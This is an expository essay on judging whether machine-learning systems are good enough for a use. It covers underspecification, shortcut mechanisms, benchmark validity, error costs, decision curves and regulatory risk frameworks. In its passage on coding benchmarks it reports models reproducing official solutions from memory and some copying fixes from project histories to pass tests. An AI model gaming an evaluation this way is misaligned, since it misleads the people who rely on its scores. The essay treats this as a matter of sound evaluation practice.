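Two systems can do equally well on every test drawn from the training population and still behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many systems that do equally well on held-out data from that population. The system the developers get depends on arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, a number that sets the network's starting weights.

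In one experiment, researchers trained the same image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed. On the standard test, the 50 models averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's rank on the standard test barely predicted its rank on the pixelated images.

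They found a similar pattern in ten copies of a system that detects diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina. The copies differed more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. In a system for diagnosing skin conditions, accuracy seemed to vary between copies for particular skin types, but chance could explain the variation for three of the four types they analysed.

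When a training procedure is underspecified, the right feature and the wrong one work equally well on the training data, so copies can differ in which they use. In a more familiar fault, the training data favor the wrong feature. One network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks did predict cancer in the training images, so every well-trained copy should have learned to use them. Evaluators can look for underspecification by asking for several copies and comparing them on shifted cases. If the copies disagree, the training data didn't determine how to treat such cases, and a test of last year's copy is weak evidence of how a retrained one will handle them.

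*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) shows that, among equally accurate medical models, a random seed determines the answer some patients get. It also shows that disagreement between the models can expose misclassifications that would otherwise go unnoticed. A clinic could run several such models and send the cases on which they differ to a doctor.

Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 60,000 images of coloured handwritten digits in which ink colour correlated with the size of the number. The networks made no errors on held-out images. But when the researchers edited single digits, the networks' answers differed from the labels based on shape in 26% of cases, and from the labels based on colour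 just as often.

The paper also proves, for a simplified class of models, that this limit applies to every method that learns only by observation. Suppose two explanations fit all the observations but disagree about 40% of possible edits. Any answer a method gives about one of those edits must be wrong under at least one explanation, so under one of the two, the method must be wrong about at least 20% of all possible edits on average. Only testing an edit on which the explanations disagree can show which is right.

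D'Amour and colleagues call evaluations that look for such differences stress tests, and describe three kinds. The first compares success across subgroups, such as patients on many medicines. The second tests the system on a shifted population, such as letters in another hospital's format. The third changes one detail of an input and checks that the output changes only as it should. For a summariser, the change might be moving the allergy from the top of the letter to the bottom.

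### Telling a sound mechanism from a shortcut

A well-known classifier of wolves and huskies relied on whether there was snow in the background. An evaluator might think a similar classifier is equally likely to use the animal's shape (a sound mechanism) or the snow (a shortcut). In ordinary photographs nearly all the wolves are on snow and nearly all the huskies aren't, so either mechanism is right 99% of the time. Any set of results from 1,000 ordinary tests is equally probable under both mechanisms, so the odds between them remain 1 to 1.

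Now the evaluator collects photographs of huskies on snow and wolves on grass, mixed with others in which the background is less misleading. Suppose that on this shifted set the sound mechanism succeeds 99% of the time and the shortcut 60%. The classifier gets 19 out of 20 right. The evidence favours the sound mechanism by

(0.99¹⁹ × 0.01) / (0.60¹⁹ × 0.40) ≈ 339,

or about 340 to 1. Twenty well-chosen cases have settled a question on which a thousand ordinary ones had no bearing.

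A single failure can change the conclusion. With 18 successes, the odds fall to about 5 to 1 in favour of the sound mechanism, and with 17 they are about 13 to 1 in favour of the shortcut. An evaluator would be wise to collect more than 20 cases, or at least to check that the one or two failures aren't mislabelled photographs.

The calculation also assumes only two possibilities. Suppose the classifier might instead use a mixture of shape and background that succeeds on 95% of shifted cases. Nineteen successes in 20 favour this mixture over the sound mechanism by about 2.3 to 1. Without any assumption about mechanisms, the evaluator can conclude from 19 successes in 20 only that the success rate on such cases is above 78%, with 95% confidence. The short test was so informative because the evaluator had already narrowed the possibilities to two, so trust in its result depends on whether that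 narrowing was justified.

Khanzadeh and colleagues encountered this difficulty in a more systematic version of the method. Their procedure keeps a list of candidate mechanisms, chooses an edit on which they disagree, and removes any that the network's answer contradicts. It stops when no permitted edit can separate the remaining candidates. This took an average of 13.6 edits per image for the coloured digits. If the network's true mechanism was on the original list, the remaining candidates predicted the network's answer to every permitted edit, within a small tolerance.

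If the true mechanism was not among the candidates, the guarantee could fail without warning. This happened when a network bypassed an internal unit that every candidate relied on. Twenty more edits, chosen at random, exposed 69% of the false guarantees. It therefore seems sensible to reserve some tests for cases that the hypotheses give no reason to check.

### Does a known flaw count against a good record?

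An evaluator may know that a system has an excellent test record and that its internal model is wrong somewhere. Philosophers disagree on whether the flaw should lower trust in the record.

Computational reliabilism is the view that someone is justified in believing a model's result if the model is reliable. Durán and Formanek developed it for computer simulations, and others have since applied it to machine learning. On this view, nobody has to understand how the model works. Users can look for signs of reliability, such as formal checks, success under varied conditions, a history of successful use and expert judgment.

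Critics answer that a model is reliable only for some range of cases, and that people need to know something about the mechanism to tell what that range is. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, concede part of this, accepting that the theory doesn't specify how the signs of reliability fit together or which cases a model is reliable for. They leave those details to each application.

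The critics' best-known case is a neural network that researchers trained to replace a computationally intensive part of a climate model. The network was very accurate on its test set but failed when the sea surface warmed by more than 4 degrees, beyond the temperatures in its training data. The philosopher Kawamleh argues that it failed because it didn't represent the physical process of convection, and that representing such processes makes climate predictions more reliable in a way that nothing else can.

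This case is less damaging to reliabilism than it looks, because anyone could have found the limit without examining the network's internals, by comparing the temperatures in the training data with those in the forecast. But this was possible only because everyone knew to compare temperatures. Photographs of dogs differ in the breed, the camera, the season and countless other ways, and a good record doesn't indicate which of these differences matters. Someone who knows that the classifier uses snow can identify the relevant difference at once. Similarly, the taxi networks' near-perfect record on ordinary routes didn't indicate that they would have trouble with detours.

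AlphaFold2's success in predicting protein shapes is hard to reconcile with the critics' position. Buijsman and Durán cite biologists who argue that the network has learned the results of folding but does not represent the energies that make a real protein fold. It works because the library of known shapes for single protein domains, the units from which larger proteins are built, is essentially complete. A biologist who distrusted it on ordinary proteins because it has the wrong mechanism would be rejecting good predictions for no benefit.

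Suppose a system has passed 3,000 random trials from its intended use, and the evaluator then discovers a flaw that causes a failure in one use in 10,000. The chance that 3,000 trials would miss it is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 74%, so the flaw is consistent with the clean record, and the evaluator doesn't need to revise the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. A flaw that caused many more failures would probably have shown up in the trials. The results would then already reflect it, and marking the system down for it again would count the same evidence twice.

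So the reliabilists seem to be right when the evaluator has a large direct test and the use will stay as it is. Those conditions often don't hold. If the flaw matters only in winter and all the trials took place in summer, even a long record won't reveal it. When the test is indirect or the use may change, the critics are right that knowing the mechanism helps to set the range. Grote and colleagues suggest a similar compromise, in which a model's purpose determines whether its inner workings matter to its reliability.

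They also warn in their review that the leading methods for explaining a network's decisions can disagree with one another or be wrong, so a reported flaw may not be real.

### Whether the test measures the right thing

All this assumes that a pass on the test is a real success. Construct validity concerns whether a test measures what people take it to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for instruments such as intelligence tests, and Freiesleben and Zezulka apply it to benchmarks. They treat validity as a property of the conclusions people draw from a score. They recommend stating the conclusion, listing what must be true for it to follow, gathering evidence on each item, and narrowing the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

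They distinguish several kinds of validity, and a stronger conclusion generally requires more of them. Here are four, applied to a test of the discharge-letter system:

| Kind of validity | Conclusion it supports | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | The system would score about the same on more letters like these | The developers tuned the system on the test letters |
| External | It would score about the same on related tests | All the letters use one hospital's format |
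| Content | It is good at summarising discharge letters | The graders ignore follow-up appointments |
| Consequential | A practice would benefit from using it | The score treats a wrong dose like a wrong date |

ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, shows how the narrowing works. Systems chose from 1,000 classes, 120 of which were dog breeds, and succeeded if any of their five guesses matched the label. For a photograph of a miniature schnauzer, the guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" would count as correct. If the dog was on a street, "standard schnauzer, giant schnauzer, mailbox, street sign, Irish terrier" would count as an error, though every guess is plausible.

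Other researchers rebuilt the ImageNet test by following the original method. Systems did about 11–14% worse on the new photographs, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores are a good guide to which system is better at classifying images, but not to how often a system will be wrong. A ranking is enough for a buyer choosing between two systems, but an evaluator deciding whether either is good enough needs to know how often it will be wrong.

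A low score can also mislead, because the outcome may be more predictable with data that the system didn't have. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams used survey data to predict outcomes for 15-year-olds, such as their school grades. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score for grades was 0.19. When researchers interviewed some of the families, they found causes that the survey had missed. For example, one child who did better than predicted had strong support from people outside the immediate family.

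Tests of coding ability have recently had faults that make scores too low as well as faults that make them too high. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from real software projects. The model reads a description of each problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models often failed. The audit found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them. In one problem, the hidden tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a correct solution with another name would fail.

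The audit covered only problems that a model often failed, so the share of faulty problems in the whole set is probably lower. But OpenAI also found that models from three companies could reproduce parts of the official solutions or problem descriptions from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors had judged almost impossible. For one of these, its written reasoning included, from memory, when the project had introduced the setting that the hidden tests required. That success wouldn't carry over to a company's private code, which wasn't in the model's training data.

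OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. Leading models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents reviewed these and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the 731). Software engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%).

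Some of the faults make correct work fail, because the hidden tests are too strict or the description is incomplete or misleading. Others let incomplete work pass, because the tests check too little. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Excluding those tasks, the engineers found about 25% of tasks faulty and the agents about 23%. The post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a similar result from a separate audit of the whole set, which found 15–24% of tasks unsolvable.

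A score of 80.3% on such a test is hard to interpret. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score 70%, so the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Its success rate on the sound tasks could be anywhere from about 72%, if it passed all the broken ones, to 100%. Copying may also have raised some scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

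The audits show that an evaluator can't get a failure rate from these scores alone and has to check a sample of the passes and failures by hand to find one. They don't show that the models are bad at programming or that their progress wasn't real.

### Combining the evidence

An evaluator may have a good direct test on ordinary cases, a smaller test on shifted ones, a worrying result from an intervention and a benchmark score of doubtful meaning. In principle, the evaluator can combine them using probability theory. The evaluator starts with the odds between two hypotheses and, for each new result, multiplies them by the ratio of the result's probability under the first hypothesis to its probability under the second.

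Suppose that after the wolf classifier's 19 successes in 20, the evaluator intervenes by removing the signal for snow from the network's activity, and the classifier's answers change more than they should. If this result is four times as probable under the shortcut as under the sound mechanism, the odds in favour of the sound mechanism fall from 339:1 to about 85:1, and the expected success rate on shifted photographs is then 98.5%. If the result is 100 times as probable under the shortcut, the odds fall to about 3.4:1 and the expected success rate to 90%.

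The arithmetic is easy, but nobody has a good way to choose between four and 100. Choosing well would require results from the same intervention on a collection of networks whose mechanisms are already known. Multiplying also requires the results to be independent, given the mechanism. If the evaluator used the same 20 photographs for both tests, one odd photograph could distort both results, and multiplying would overstate the evidence.

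Some evidence doesn't need to be weighed. If the summariser can't read one hospital's file format, it is inadequate for that hospital, however many good summaries it produces for others. A benchmark score that fits both hypotheses equally well can be ignored when choosing between them, even if it is high.

For the rest, evaluators usually rely on judgment they don't explain. The Rhine delta researchers asked a series of questions about their model's design and performance, answered yes to each, and concluded that the model was good enough. They didn't explain why those answers were sufficient together. Reliabilism has the same gap because its signs of reliability have no weights. So does the last step of Freiesleben and Zezulka's procedure, where evaluators are supposed to narrow a conclusion but have no rule for how far.

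One likely reason for leaving out explicit weights is that they would be guesses, which are easier to attack when written down. Another is that committee members can agree on a verdict while disagreeing about what supports it, and explicit weights would reopen the argument. Leaving the weights out makes the verdict harder for others to check.

An evaluator without reliable numbers can try several plausible weights and report whether the verdict changes. For the wolf classifier, a sensible threshold for refusal might be three failures in the 20 shifted photographs, the point at which the evidence starts to favour the explanation that the classifier relies on the shortcut.

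## Deciding how much error the task can bear

A test might show that a system misses ten of every hundred ill patients, but the evaluator needs a bar to judge whether that is too many. The bar is the level of success or the limit on error that a system must meet before anyone approves it for a use. It depends on how bad each kind of mistake is and on what people would do without the system.

### Misses and false alarms

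Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people for a disease that 100 of them have. It can use one of two systems and treat everyone that system flags, or use neither and treat everybody or nobody. Each system can miss an ill person or raise a false alarm about a healthy one. Let r be the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss.

| Option | Misses | False alarms | Cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
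| System A | 10 | 180 | 10r + 180 |
| System B | 30 | 45 | 30r + 45 |
| Treat nobody | 100 | 0 | 100r |
| Treat everybody | 0 | 900 | 900 |

A beats B when 10r + 180 is less than 30r + 45, which means r is more than 6.75. Switching from B to A finds 20 more ill people and treats 135 more healthy ones, or 6.75 healthy people for each extra ill person. By the same arithmetic, A beats treating nobody when r is more than 2 and beats treating everybody when r is less than 72.

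A makes the same mistakes in all four of the following cases, but whether the clinic should use it depends on r. If the treatment is a risky operation for a disease that rarely does harm, r might be 1, and the clinic would do better to treat nobody than to use A. At r = 4, A is better than having no system but worse than B. At r = 20, A is the best of the four options. If the treatment is a cheap, safe pill for a deadly infection, r might be 100, and the clinic would do better to treat everybody than to use A.

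These costs set the limit on error. At r = 20, treating everybody costs 900 and treating nobody costs 2,000, so a system is worth using only if it costs less than 900. A system that misses 10 people could raise almost 700 false alarms and still be worth using. But if the clinic already has B, which costs 645, a new system with 10 misses must raise fewer than 445 false alarms to be an improvement.

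The limit also depends on how common the disease is. If only 10 people in 1,000 are ill and A makes mistakes at the same rates, it misses one ill person and raises 198 false alarms. A then beats treating nobody only when r is above 22, and beats B only when r is above 74.25. A system good enough for a specialist clinic, where many patients are ill, may therefore be unsuitable for screening the general population.

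### Decision curves

Many doctors would find it hard to put a number on r. They may find it easier to say how probable an illness has to be before they would treat it. If someone is ill with probability p, leaving them untreated has an expected cost of p × r and treating them has an expected cost of 1 − p. The two are equal at the threshold probability

p_t = 1 / (1 + r),

so a doctor who would treat anyone with at least a 5% chance of being ill is using an r of 19.

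Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin built decision curve analysis on this idea in 2006. For each threshold, the analyst calculates

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p_t / (1 − p_t),

where TP is the number of ill people the system flags, FP is the number of false alarms and n is the number of people screened. Treating nobody always has a net benefit of zero. Plotting net benefit against the threshold gives a curve for each option, and the highest curve at a given threshold shows the best choice there. These are some points on the curves for the screening example:

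| Threshold | r | System A | System B | Treat everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | −0.090 | 0.025 | −0.800 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.045 | 0.059 | −0.125 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.070 | 0.065 | 0.000 |
| 5% | 19 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.053 |
| 1% | 99 | 0.088 | 0.070 | 0.091 |

A net benefit of 0.070 is as good as finding 70 ill people in every 1,000 with no false alarms. The curves for A and B cross at a threshold of about 13%, which corresponds to r = 6.75. A clinic that knows only that its threshold is between 5% and 10% can therefore choose A.

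Many systems output a probability instead of a yes or no, and the user picks a cutoff above which to act. For these systems, the analyst moves the cutoff along with the threshold, so the numbers of true and false alarms change from point to point. A and B could be the same network with a low and a high cutoff, in which case the clinic only has to choose the cutoff.

### Who should judge the cost of being wrong

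Philosophers have long disagreed about whether judgements like the choice of r belong in science. *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling* (Karaca, 2021) traces the dispute to an argument that Richard Rudner made in 1953 and Heather Douglas later extended. No amount of evidence makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, so accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting a hypothesis inductive risk.

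Judging whether a system is good enough carries this risk too. If A's 10 misses come from a test on 100 ill people, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate is about 5% to 18%. At r = 50, A's weighted errors total 680 if it really misses 10 ill people in 100, which is better than the 900 for treating everybody. If it misses 18, they total 1,080, which is worse. The evaluator can approve A now and risk harming patients, or pay for a larger test and delay a system that may well be an improvement. The evaluator can't choose between these from the test results alone.

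Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is on the evidence, and don't need to accept or reject it. The people who act on the hypothesis should weigh the consequences. His example was the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A doctor about to vaccinate a child and a vet about to vaccinate a monkey may reasonably require different levels of certainty. A scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis for both of them creates an unnecessary conflict between their interests.

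Critics answer that scientists make these judgements before anyone reports a probability. Douglas pointed out that scientists also risk error when they accept data, methods and interpretations, and Daniel Steel added that a probability depends on all of these. In the screening test, for example, somebody had to decide whether borderline biopsies counted as disease. Counting them as healthy might have removed several of A's misses.

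This answer shows that such judgements enter into a reported probability, but not that they change it much. Eric Winsberg argued that they matter a good deal in estimates of the uncertainty of climate predictions, and Wendy Parker replied that he had exaggerated. An evaluator can often find out how much they matter by reversing the doubtful choices and repeating the calculation. If A's miss rate goes from 10% to 11% when the borderline biopsies count as disease, Jeffrey's division of labour works well enough. If it goes to 25%, the clinic needs to know who classified the biopsies and for what reasons.

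### Costs inside the training

Karaca argues that values affect learned systems even earlier, while developers are building them. Training reduces a total penalty for mistakes, and the developers can make one kind of mistake count for more than the other. In Karaca's main example, a bank trains a system to accept or reject credit applications. A bank that wants to lend freely will penalize rejecting a good customer more heavily, while a cautious bank will penalize accepting a bad one more heavily. The same data then produce two different systems. The data don't determine which penalties to use, so the developers have to consider which mistakes the bank can tolerate.

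If the finished system outputs only "accept" or "reject", a customer whose priorities differ from the developers' can't undo the developers' choice. A system that outputs probabilities leaves more of the decision to the user, as Jeffrey wanted, provided its probabilities are accurate around the user's cutoff.

The harm done by each kind of mistake also affects which measure of performance is suitable. Accuracy, the share of all cases that a system gets right, can be misleading when few people are ill. In the screening example, treating nobody is 90% accurate, compared with 81% for A and 92.5% for B. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, which amounts to setting r at 1.

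For conditions that few people have, Karaca prefers the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with precision (the share of flagged people who are really ill). It is

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity),

which gives 0.49 for A and 0.65 for B. But these scores are the same whatever r is, so a clinic with an r of 20 that relied on F1 would choose the wrong system. Karaca also recommends a ROC plot, which shows sensitivity against the rate of false alarms. This is more helpful here because it shows that A is better on one measure and B on the other, and the clinic can then use its own r to choose between them.

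Karaca concludes that measuring how well a system fits the test data doesn't involve social values, but judging whether the fit is good enough for the intended use does. This seems right, and it means that two clinics can accept the same test results and still disagree about whether the system is good enough. Karaca also counts the choice of measure as free of values, which is harder to accept, since F1 ranks B higher regardless of how much harm a miss does.

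### Costs inside the purpose

Letting values help decide whether a system is good enough could let an evaluator approve whatever is convenient. Lusk and Elliott (2022), in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*, try to avoid this by building on Parker's account of adequacy. They argue that anyone who gives values such as safety or cost a role in scientific assessment has to accept that the assessment aims at more than truth. Otherwise the values would have to serve as evidence, and a hypothesis would become more believable because people wanted it to be true.

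They think the values belong in the purpose. A purpose can include practical requirements, such as that a model needs little computing power. These requirements help determine what counts as adequate, and the evidence then shows whether the model is adequate. The clinic could add to its purpose statement that, at r = 20, the system must cost less than treating everybody. Whether A meets this requirement is a factual question, and people who disagree about r can still agree on the answer.

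This makes the main value judgement visible, so that patients and managers can dispute it before the test. It doesn't remove Rudner's problem, because someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough to accept that A meets the requirement. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* describes a helpful rule of Douglas's, under which values can influence how much evidence people require but cannot serve directly as reasons for accepting or rejecting a claim. For example, a hospital can insist on a larger trial because misses are deadly, but it cannot conclude that misses are rare because it has already paid for the system.

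### Using an output without believing it

Someone can approve a system for a use without believing everything it outputs. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen drew a similar distinction for scientific theories. He held that accepting a theory means believing it is right about what people can observe and committing to work with it, but doesn't require believing what it implies about things nobody can observe. L. Jonathan Cohen's *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992) describes belief as a disposition to feel that something is true, and acceptance as a policy of reasoning as if it were. People can choose what to accept in a way they can't choose what to believe.

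A doctor who uses system A needs this distinction. A flags 270 people, of whom 90 are ill. At r = 20 the doctor should treat all 270, but shouldn't believe that any particular one of them is ill, because the chance is only one in three. Of the 730 people A doesn't flag, 10 are ill, or about 1.4%. These two figures explain the limits on r in the screening example, because a one-in-three chance of illness justifies treatment only if r is above 2, and a 1.4% chance only if r is above 72.

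Problems arise when someone accepts an output for one decision and other people later treat it as a fact. If the clinic records a flag as a diagnosis, a surgeon may later operate because of it, although a major operation requires much more certainty than a course of pills. It is safer to record that A flagged the patient and that about a third of the patients it flags are ill.

The same applies to a system's internal model. An astronomer could rely on the orbit network's predicted positions without accepting the strange forces the researchers derived from it.

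### Asking for more evidence when the stakes are higher

Regulators can require more evidence for riskier uses without giving r a numerical value. *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft from the US Food and Drug Administration, sets out a seven-step framework for AI models that provide evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The framework starts with the question the model should help answer and ends with a decision on whether the model is adequate for its context of use.

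The third step is to rate the model's risk, which depends on two things. Model influence is how much the model's output counts compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the results of a wrong decision would be, taking into account how probable they are. The FDA illustrates the ratings with two made-up drugs:

| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Predicts which trial participants are at low risk of a life-threatening reaction and can go home after a dose | Checks from images whether vials contain the right volume |
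| Influence | High: nothing else decides who goes home | Low: the manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch |
| Consequence | High | High |
| Model risk | High | Medium |

The FDA recommends stricter performance criteria for high-risk models and wants companies to describe those criteria in more detail. If the evidence isn't good enough for the level of risk, a company can add other evidence so that less depends on the model. It can also test the model more rigorously, train it on more data, add safeguards, try another kind of model, or revise or abandon its use of the model.

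When the stakes are very high, using other evidence may be the only realistic option. In earlier trials of drug A, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours, so the model has to do better than keeping everyone in hospital. Suppose that sending home one person who then has the reaction is as bad as keeping 5,000 people in hospital unnecessarily. The model is then worth using only if fewer than about 1 in 5,000 of the people it sends home have the reaction. Showing this with 95% confidence would require about 15,000 people to go home without a reaction, far more than most drug trials enrol. Having a doctor review each decision would reduce the model's influence, but the FDA would then want the company to test how well the doctor and the model perform together.

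The framework is less precise than the screening calculation, because a rating of "high" doesn't give a company a maximum number of misses. Neither factor covers the harm of doing without the model, such as keeping people in hospital unnecessarily. The FDA does weigh benefits against risks when it assesses the drugs themselves.

The framework isn't binding and was still a draft in mid-2026, according to *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* (Drug Discovery News). *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the departures of the agency's commissioner and chief AI officer have made the pace of its AI plans uncertain. But regulators continue to scale their requirements to risk. *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes ten principles that the FDA and the European Medicines Agency published in January,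 which include a risk-based approach. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a possible framework for medical devices that use generative AI, which also has two axes of risk.

### From a safety target to an error limit

In aviation, engineers start from a numerical safety target for the whole system, and Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, shows how to derive an error limit for a neural network from it. The example is a system that warns pilots when their aircraft is taxiing towards a No Entry sign. A camera films the view ahead, and the network looks for the sign in each image. The derivation goes like this:

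1. Aviation authorities allow less serious failures to happen more often. Pilots look for the signs themselves and the warning is only a backup, so a faulty warning counts as minor. The target for minor failures is at most one in 1,000 flight hours.
2. Engineers use a fault tree, a diagram of the component failures that could cause the problem, to divide this allowance among the components. The part of the system that detects signs may miss 2 signs in 10,000 taxi operations.
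3. The aircraft's speed and braking and the pilot's reaction time leave enough time for 12 images. The system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of them, so it misses the sign if the network fails on 7 or more.
4. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability p, independently of the other images, then

P(system misses the sign) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12,

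where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result equals the target when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the limit at 0.1 to leave a margin.

The network is therefore allowed to miss the sign in one image out of ten, even though the system is allowed to miss only one sign in 5,000. Without this calculation, an evaluator might have rejected a 10% miss rate as too high for an aircraft. Pai estimates that checking the limit would take about 26,000 independent test images.

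The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that misses are independent. The camera takes all 12 images within a second or two, so they show the same sign in the same light. In the extreme case where the network either detects the sign in all 12 or misses it in all 12, a 10% miss rate per image means the system misses 10% of signs, which is 500 times the target.

A less extreme case can also exceed the target error rate. Suppose the network misses the sign in 5% of images in normal light but in 70% when the sun is low, which happens on one approach in 1,000. Its average miss rate is still about 5%, half the limit. But on about 88% of the low-sun approaches, it misses the sign in at least 7 of the 12 images. Overall, the system then misses almost 9 signs in 10,000, more than four times the target. The evaluator would therefore need to test whole sequences of images, including some in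 poor light, as well as single images.

Pai's limit also applies only to misses, because the analysis covers only situations where a sign is present. Requiring fewer than 6 detections would make misses rarer but would probably cause more false warnings, which pilots might learn to ignore.

### Rare, severe mistakes

The low-sun example involves mistakes that cluster in a few cases. An average can also hide mistakes that are much worse than the others. Suppose that 5 of the 100 ill people in the screening example have a fast-growing form of the disease. Missing one of them is as bad as 500 false alarms, and missing anyone else who is ill is as bad as 10. The average cost of missing an ill person is then

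(5 × 500 + 95 × 10) / 100 = 34.5,

and with r = 34.5, A is clearly better than B. But suppose that A's 10 misses include 4 of the fast-growing cases, while all of B's 30 misses are slow-growing ones. A's total cost is then 4 × 500 + 6 × 10 + 180 = 2,240, and B's is 30 × 10 + 45 = 345. Using one average cost for all misses would have led the clinic to choose the wrong system by a wide margin. The evaluator needs to know which ill people each system misses as well as how many.

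Some mistakes are so rare that an ordinary test is unlikely to include one. Suppose a discharge-letter summariser makes a small mistake in 2% of letters and a potentially fatal one in 1 letter out of 100,000, and that the harm is scored as 1 for a small mistake and 10,000 for a potentially fatal one. The expected harm per letter is 0.02 from small mistakes and 0.1 from potentially fatal ones, so the potentially fatal ones account for about five sixths of the total. Yet a random test of 500 letters has a 99.5% chance of containing none of them.

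A stricter limit for severe mistakes is of little use unless the evaluator deliberately looks for them, for example by testing the summariser on letters that mention several drugs with similar names. Such a test can show that a severe mistake is possible and what triggers it. To estimate how often it will happen, the evaluator must also find out how common such letters are in ordinary use. If the estimate is too uncertain to show that the system meets the limit, the practice can have a pharmacist check every summary that changes a dose, which reduces the harm even if nobody knows the exact rate.

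## Judging a system whose purposes are only partly specified

The screening clinic knew which disease it was looking for and, once it had chosen r, what a good system had to achieve. Evaluators often know less. A company that releases a general chatbot can't list everything its customers will do with it, and even the buyer of a narrow tool usually leaves something out of the statement of purpose. A purpose is only partly specified when some of its content, weights, users or limits are still unsettled at the time someone has to judge the system.

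### Five ways a purpose can be incomplete

A system's purpose may be stated in vague terms. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) discusses a competition in which developers built systems to caption photographs. The developers had examples of good captions, but nobody could write a rule for deciding whether a caption was correct, so they used machine learning. The judges were people, who can disagree. Tax software is different because a tax return is either right or wrong.

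A vague purpose for the whole system also makes it hard to say what each part is for. In one captioning system, the first part listed the objects in a photograph, the second wrote 500 possible sentences about them, and the third picked one. For one photograph, the first part wrongly listed a computer, and the system's caption was "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer." When researchers corrected the list, the caption got worse. It described a person wearing glasses and holding the bear, although the list included no person. The second part often invented objects to make a sentence more plausible, which was a fault in some captions but helped in others.

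A purpose may also have several parts whose relative importance is unspecified. The Rhine delta researchers wanted a model that was accurate, fast and transparent. No one can tell from such a list how much accuracy to give up for a model that runs in a tenth of the time.

A system's future users may be unknown. Engineers gave the Mars rover Curiosity gyroscopes and accelerometers to help it stay upright on steep, rocky ground. Bokulich and Parker describe how the geoscientist Kevin Lewis and his colleagues later used the sensors' readings to measure gravity and infer the density of the rock below. Lewis's team concluded that sediment had never filled the crater to the height of the mountain inside it. An evaluator judging the sensors for navigation would have had no reason to ask whether they were good enough for geology.

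Some limits are so obvious that nobody states them. The sample statement for discharge letters doesn't forbid the system from sending patients' letters to strangers or altering the hospital's original. The practice would reject a system that did either, but that system could still meet every requirement in the statement.

The purpose can also change as people use the system. Suppose the practice's staff start searching old summaries for patients who are overdue for a blood test. Omitting a test that the hospital had already done was harmless when GPs read the summaries to find new tasks, but now it leads the practice to call in a patient for a test they don't need.

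An evaluator can settle vague words and missing weights by asking the buyer, but this is less useful when the users haven't arrived yet or when nobody has thought of the limit.

### The argument that there is nothing to judge

These gaps suggest an argument that nobody can judge a general-purpose system at all:

1. Whether a system is adequate depends on a purpose.
2. A general-purpose system has no settled purpose.
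3. So there is no fact about whether a general-purpose system is adequate.

The first premise follows from Parker's definitions, which still apply when nobody states a purpose, provided that "a purpose" can mean a range of purposes. People call a kitchen knife good without saying what they will cut, but they are judging it by what kitchen knives are commonly used for. Sellers' promises about quality also cover buyers who state no purpose. Under the UK's Sale of Goods Act 1979, one test of quality is whether goods are fit for all the purposes for which people commonly buy goods of that kind.

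Parker allows for this. An evaluator can ask which purposes a model is adequate for in some context that its users could actually bring about. An evaluator can also first measure how accurately the model represents its subject, without any purpose in mind, and use the results when a purpose comes up. Parker's view only requires that people eventually learn something about adequacy from the evaluation.

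The second premise is true if it means that a chatbot has no single purpose, but false if it means that people use the chatbot without any purpose. Someone who asks it to translate a tenancy agreement has a fairly definite one. There is a separate fact about whether the chatbot is adequate for each purpose, such as translating tenancy agreements for people who can't read the original or writing birthday poems.

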